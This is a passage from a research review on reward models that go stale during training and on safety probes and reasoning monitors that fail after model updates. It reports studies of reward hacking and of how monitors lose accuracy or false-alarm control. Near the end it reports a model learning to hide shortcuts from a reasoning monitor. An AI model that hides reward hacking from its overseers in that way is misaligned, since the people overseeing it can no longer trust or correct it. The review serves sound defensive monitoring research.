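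| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the simulated judge's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO using successive reward models, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

A developer could use only the version in the second row, and its advantage is small. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each method had only one training run.

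The Llama experiment compared the trained models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training made Llama worse than it was at the start. The simulated judge was also a poor substitute for a person checking whether answers are true, because it favored answers to which it assigned higher probability. The analysis explains a real gap in the usual gradient, but the evidence that this gap causes serious harm comes from the simulations, where the reward model was too simple for its task.

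### Updating the judge without new human labels

Human labels are expensive, so several methods try to keep the reward model up to date without them. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, which gives the reward model access to the AI model's internal activity as well as its answers. Because this activity changes during training, it is meant to help the reward model keep up with changes in the AI model.

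R2M relies mostly on the original reward model at first and gives more weight to the internal activity later. After each update to the AI model, it retrains only the parts of the reward model that read this activity and produce the score. For training data, it treats the highest-scoring answer in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one. It also pushes apart the scores within each group, because they tend to bunch together late in training.

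On a test set of preferences, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one AI model and 78.6% with another. In a summarisation task, the trained model's win rate was 81.6%, compared with 75.3% when the reward model was frozen. A simpler method that retrained only the scoring layer reached 66.9%, so retraining a reward model on its own outputs can be worse than not retraining it.

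Wang, Wu and colleagues later tested R2M against their own method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) and found smaller gains. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow general instructions, adjusted for answer length.

| Tested by | AI model | Frozen reward model | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 35.6% |
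| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 17.5% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 51.7% | 52.0% |

Without the adjustment for length, R2M lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5-3B from 24.4% to 21.1% in the later tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried the rule of labelling the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on its own, which left a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks almost unchanged, at 76.0% or 76.1%. They explain that the rule pushes the two scores apart even if the answers are equally good, so the reward model learns superficial differences. Their method, which ignores answers that score close to the reward model's expected score for that prompt, reached 77.3%. Both methods still take their labels from the reward model, so neither can do much about its confident mistakes.

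In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an AI "designer" outside the reward model to look for its mistakes. Their method is for creative writing and roleplay, where AI judges score answers against written criteria. Every five training steps, the designer examines recent answers and how they earned their scores, then proposes several changes to the criteria, how the judges score, or how their scores are combined. EvoRS tests each proposal on the same recent answers and keeps the current system if none is an improvement.

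Changing the criteria alone may not be enough. If an AI model starts to invent statistics, for example, a new criterion about evidence may hardly lower the score of an answer that does well on everything else. A separate deduction for invented facts would lower it more.

Li and colleagues compared EvoRS with the same initial reward system kept fixed. The hacking rates measure how often answers show known tricks for earning reward.

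| | Writing score | Hacking in writing | Roleplay score | Hacking in roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed reward system | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Another run used EvoRS's final reward system, unchanged, from the start. It scored only 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for roleplay. The reward system that worked well at the end of training therefore did not work well for the whole of it, perhaps because it had been adapted to an AI model that had already improved.

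The roleplay result is the best evidence here for revising a judge during training, but three AI models graded the final answers, and people might not share their preferences. R2M takes less compute to run and works with ordinary reward models, but EvoRS has a better way to detect mistaken high scores.

### A frozen judge that stayed accurate

Reward models don't always go out of date. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a judge that never changed, and the judge's scores were about as accurate at the end of training as at the beginning.

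The judge reads a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked the judge each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first option. They then adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from four other AI models. The judge did not see the correct answers during training, but the researchers used them to check its scores on all 25,600 solutions that the AI model wrote.

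The judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 7 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.074). More importantly for overoptimisation, its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate throughout training. The AI model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the correct answers supplied the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random. Solutions got longer, but by the same amount as when the correct answers supplied the reward, so the added length was not a way to exploit the judge.

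Calibration was probably not the main reason the judge stayed accurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model and adjusted with the same labels. Its calibration error was about twice as large, at 0.141, but its average score also stayed within a fairly narrow band, 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth. The two experiments shared other conditions that may matter more.

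The judge had about 26 billion parameters and the AI model had 1.7 billion, so the judge could probably solve many of the problems itself. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the AI model was several times larger than its reward model. The problems were also mathematical, so whether a final answer was correct didn't depend on taste, and a judge that can do the mathematics can check an unfamiliar kind of solution. Training lasted only 100 steps, which gave the AI model little time to find the judge's weaknesses. The researchers did only one training run with each reward, and their company built the judge.

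The judge did worse when the problems changed. In a run on problems that the AI model usually failed, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. The adjustment had come from a mixture of easier and harder problems and didn't suit a set in which most solutions were wrong. Correct solutions received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much weaker signal than rewards of 1 and 0. But the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, so the AI model does not seem to have learned to exploit it.

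The judge was also overconfident about code. When it gave a solution a probability above 0.9 of being correct, the solution was correct only 74% of the time, perhaps because reading a program doesn't reveal every case in which it fails. Adjusting the judge with 100 labelled programs cut its calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

The main condition uses a much larger model as the judge. Developers of the most capable models can't easily copy this, because they have no such model. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4 judges its own outputs in training. Self-judging may still work where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as it often is in mathematics.

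Any developer can check a judge on fresh answers, though. With 100 newly labelled solutions, an error like the one on the hard problems (0.28 against 0.17) would be about three times the standard error, so the developer would probably notice it. For essays or advice, people have to provide the labels, so the check would miss any wrong answers that had become persuasive enough to convince them.

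## Monitors that go out of date when a model is updated

A reward model goes out of date gradually as training changes the AI model's answers, but a monitor can go out of date in a single step, when a developer updates the AI model and keeps the old monitor. This is a particular risk for probes, which are small classifiers that read an AI model's internal activity and flag conditions such as a harmful request. A probe costs much less to run than a second AI model that checks every conversation, and it can use information that never appears in the text. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi lists probes among the safeguards for Google's October 2026 model of that name.

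### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers known as activations, often several thousand of them. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant.

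Training the probe does not change the AI model. A developer runs labelled prompts through the model, some harmful and some benign, records the activations, and looks for the probe weights that best separate the two groups. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability that the prompt is harmful and chooses the weights that make the labels most likely.

The probe also needs a threshold. One way to set it is to score benign prompts that were not used in training and choose the score that only 1% of them reach. With 1,000 benign prompts, that is about the tenth-highest score. The threshold determines the probe's operating point, which is the share of benign prompts it wrongly flags and the share of harmful prompts it detects.

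Researchers often judge probes by AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 5 and 2, and two benign prompts score 3 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

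A probe has one weight for each position in the list of activations. If an update changes what the twelfth activation responds to, the probe still multiplies that activation by the old weight.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often updating a model spoils a probe. Duan trained probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models and applied the unchanged probes to the new versions. Three of the four kinds of monitor were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, respectively. The fourth, the refusal monitor, had to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

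Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were fine-tuning, meaning further training on a particular kind of example. All seven used versions of LoRA, which trains a small add-on without changing the original parameters. Duan ran some add-ons separately and merged others into the model. In QLoRA, the add-on is trained on top of a quantised model.

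| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | none |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

A large drop here means that AUC fell by at least 0.05. Nearly the same probes failed with or without merging, so the cause must be the changed weights and not the way the model runs. Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it evidently preserves most of the activations too.

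The 2,520 cases provide less evidence than 2,520 independent cases would, because they come from only 84 combinations of AI model, monitor and update. Duan measured each combination at six layers, with five probes per layer trained on overlapping samples. The difference between 3% and 43% is large enough to be convincing anyway, but the difference between 43% and 54% may not be.

The kind of monitor mattered almost as much as the kind of update. Large drops occurred in 8% of cases for monitors of refusal, 21% for high-stakes situations, 36% for harmful requests and 57% for personal information. Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace small details of the text, such as personal information, more easily than broad themes such as harm. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information, which may have disturbed the activations that the personal-information monitor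 uses. But changing a behaviour does not always spoil its monitor, since training a model in refusal left the refusal monitor mostly intact.

AUC can also understate the damage. For the high-stakes monitor, the median fall in AUC was only 0.014, but the median fall in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate was 12 percentage points. AUC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor that must keep false alarms rare uses only the strictest ones.

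### A signal that has moved

A probe could fail after an update because the AI model no longer represents the difference between harmful and benign prompts, or because it represents the difference somewhere else. Suppose a model has two activations. Before the update, the first is high for harmful prompts and low for benign ones, and the second is noise. The probe therefore has weights of 1 and 0. If the update swaps the two activations, the probe reads only noise and its AUC falls to 0.5. A new probe with weights of 0 and 1 would work as well as the old one did.

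To find out whether the signal had moved or vanished, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the signal had usually moved.

Retraining requires labelled prompts, but Duan also tested a repair that doesn't. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a formula that converts the new activations into estimates of the old ones. The old probe then reads the converted activations. In the example with two activations, the formula would swap them back.

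Duan tried this realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, because a probe only had to regain half its lost AUC or rise above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would have passed with 0.71. Typical results were much better, and AUC for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. AUC got worse when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations or used a random formula, so the repair depends on matching the two models.

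Duan also trained a predictor to estimate how far each probe's AUC would fall, using only information available before the updated model had been tested. For kinds of update not in its training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. A developer with dozens of probes could use such a predictor to decide which to check first.

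### The same ranking with fifteen times the false alarms

That study reports both the damage and the repairs mainly in terms of AUC. But a probe in use has a threshold, and Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that an update can ruin a probe's performance at its threshold while barely changing its AUC.

Suppose benign prompts score 0 on average and harmful prompts score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of benign prompts reach. The table shows what happens when all the scores change in the same way.

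| Change | Threshold | False alarms | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 2.33 | 15.2% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Every score shrinks by a fifth | 2.33 | 0.2% | 18% | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 1.3, threshold reset | 3.63 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which none of these changes affects. But the threshold is fixed, so the share of prompts scoring above it changes.

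Shire and Kim observed a case close to the second row. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, and applied it to its developer's instruction-tuned version. The false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and the detection rate rose from 40% to 79%, while AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911.

Although the probe detects more harmful prompts after the update, its alarms become nearly useless. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, about one alarm in 26 is genuine before the update and one in 190 after it. The probe is also likely to annoy people who ask harmless questions that sound dangerous. At a middle layer of the same model, it flagged 5% of such questions before the update and 48% after it.

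Shire and Kim examined 18 cases, drawn from 16 updates between publicly released models. False alarms at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one and stayed between those limits in seven. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone out of date. The case where false alarms fell by more than half is arguably the most worrying, because the monitor also missed more harmful requests, and users don't complain about those as they would about frequent false alarms. In that case, an update of Mistral 7B's instruction-following version from 0.1 to 0.2, detection dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUC changed only from 0.978 to 0.973.

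Most of the increases came from updates that started with a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine such cases. Shire and Kim's other nine cases were later training steps and new releases, and only three crossed either limit. A company's update to a finished chatbot is usually more like the second group. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

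Duan found many large drops in AUC, while Shire and Kim found none. Differences between their probes probably contributed. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over the whole prompt and chose the best layer. Duan used at most about 700 training prompts, read only the last position in the prompt and included all six layers probed. Shire and Kim also saw AUC fall by as much as 0.11 in layers other than the best one. Careful probe design may therefore preserve the ranking, but it evidently doesn't keep the threshold accurate.

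### Why the scores shift

Changes in the average and spread of the benign scores explain most of the change in false alarms. If the average stays at 0 in the example but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.3, false alarms rise from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new average and spread, then compared the resulting false-alarm rate with the actual new rate. In the second group of updates, the two rates were within a factor of 1.5 of each other in 90% of 63 cases, which included several layers for each update. When they adjusted only the average, this fell to 73%.

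The kind of fine-tuning also matters, and training meant to make a model safer can disrupt a safety monitor more than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model for 100 steps on general instructions, and separately on safety data. At the worst layer, false alarms were 1.4 times the target after the general training and 10.5 times after the safety training.

Comparing the old and new activations directly does not reliably warn that a monitor has gone out of date. On a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical, the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.99 at every layer tested, yet false alarms roughly tripled. AUC doesn't give much warning either. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first group, a check based on Duan's criteria caught 2% of the cases in which false alarms had doubled or halved.

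A much simpler check caught 94%. The developer keeps the benign prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the new model and counts how many reach the threshold. This check also raised a warning in 11% of the cases where the rate had stayed within the limits, partly because a 1% rate on 1,000 prompts is only ten alarms. Estimating the rate from the average and spread of the scores worked about as well.

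### Resetting the threshold

If the ranking is intact, the developer can keep the old probe and reset its threshold by running the stored benign prompts through the new model and scoring them with the probe. In the example, the top 1% of benign scores now starts at 3.63 instead of 2.33, and moving the threshold to 3.63 restores the original operating point exactly.

Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine cases from the first group. The false alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Those figures are averages over many random divisions of the prompts, but a developer resets the threshold only once. With ten prompts above the threshold, chance typically moves the true rate by about a third, from 1% to 0.7% or 1.3%. A larger set of stored prompts would reduce this error.

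Resetting the threshold controls false alarms but does not guarantee detection. For the base Mistral model, detection was 35% after the reset, slightly below the original 40%, because the update had also made the ranking a little worse. Measuring detection requires labelled harmful prompts, which a developer who trained the probe should already have.

The stored prompts also have to resemble what users send. Shire and Kim cite another team's finding that resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate only if the benign prompts come from the population for which the developer originally set it. Using recent traffic instead creates a different problem, because some of it is harmful. In one test, Shire and Kim reset the threshold to flag the same share of all traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, this raised the threshold too far, and detection fell to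 between 21% and 32%.

Realignment can leave the false-alarm rate wrong, even though this repair succeeded in all 111 of Duan's cases. A formula that estimates the old activations from the new ones is never perfect, and regression tends to pull uncertain estimates towards the average. If it shrinks every score by a fifth, AUC stays the same but detection halves, as the fourth row of the table shows.

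Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting the formula, because Duan did not specify one. Both kept AUC within Duan's limits in every case. With a regression that penalises large coefficients, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, which included nine fine-tuned models. With a formula that can only rotate or reflect the activations, it missed by that much in 13 of the 27. The second method may have done better because it cannot shrink the activations.

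These results are compatible with Duan's because the two studies measured different things. They suggest that a developer should realign a probe only if its ranking has worsened, and should then reset the threshold whether or not the probe was realigned.

### Probes that work on more than one model

Another approach is a probe that depends less on where a model stores its information. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by how closely it resembles each of a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts. They join the activations from all layers into one long list and measure the angle between the prompt's list and each example's list. The probe's only inputs are these angles. If an update rotates all the activations together, a standard probe may fail, but the angles stay the same. The method also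 works for two models whose lists have different lengths, because each model produces one angle per example.

The developer has to run the examples through each new model, but doesn't need labels for that model. On a set of safety prompts called BeaverTails, these probes had an average AUC of 0.95 on the model they were trained on, compared with 0.97 for standard probes. On a different model, their AUC was 0.86. At predicting early on whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, a probe trained on another model did as well as a standard probe trained on the model itself, with both scoring 0.78.

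The probes don't transfer to every model. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mathematics probes trained on other models scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.79, so the information was present in the model. BeaverTails probes scored 0.63 on Gemma 3 12B, but that estimate is rough because the model gave very few unsafe answers.

Moving a probe to an updated version of the same model should be easier than moving it to an unrelated one. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on examples of refusal and found that their own probes kept more of their accuracy than standard probes did. But this test used the data behind Duan's refusal monitor, which was harmed least by updates, so the personal-information monitor would have been a harder test.

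The operating point is still a problem here. Bakker and Louizos report larger losses from moving probes between models when they measure detection at a 10% false-alarm rate instead of AUC. Adding the same amount to every list of activations changes the angles, so the scores of a probe that reads angles can still shift. A developer would still have to check the threshold on each new model.

### Training on what the monitor reads

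In all these cases, the update had nothing to do with the monitor, so the change was drift, like driver B's new delivery schedule. The signal mostly remained, and the developer could find it again. If training rewards or penalises what the monitor reads, the change is reactive, and the signal itself can become less informative.

Google observed this with a different kind of monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check that reasoning, usually with the help of another AI model, for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score.

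Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. The run was small and was not part of any released model's training, including Argon's. Over the course of it:

- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
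- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could therefore have found 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and only 64 at the end. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as their traces in the solutions, the number the model mentioned fell by about 10%, so the monitor would have shown a modest improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

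In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring system, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, though it rests on one small run and one comparison.

Resetting a monitor's threshold can't help it detect a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention. A developer would have to look for the shortcut elsewhere, such as in the solution itself. Google's figures concern written reasoning, so they don't show whether a probe would lose its signal in the same way.

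thezvi quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. The policy has a cost, because the cases a monitor catches would make convenient training examples. Google still uses them to find and fix weaknesses in its training tasks, which removes the opportunity for a shortcut without penalising the model for mentioning it.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that the effects can carry over to later models if developers use the affected model's reasoning to start training them.
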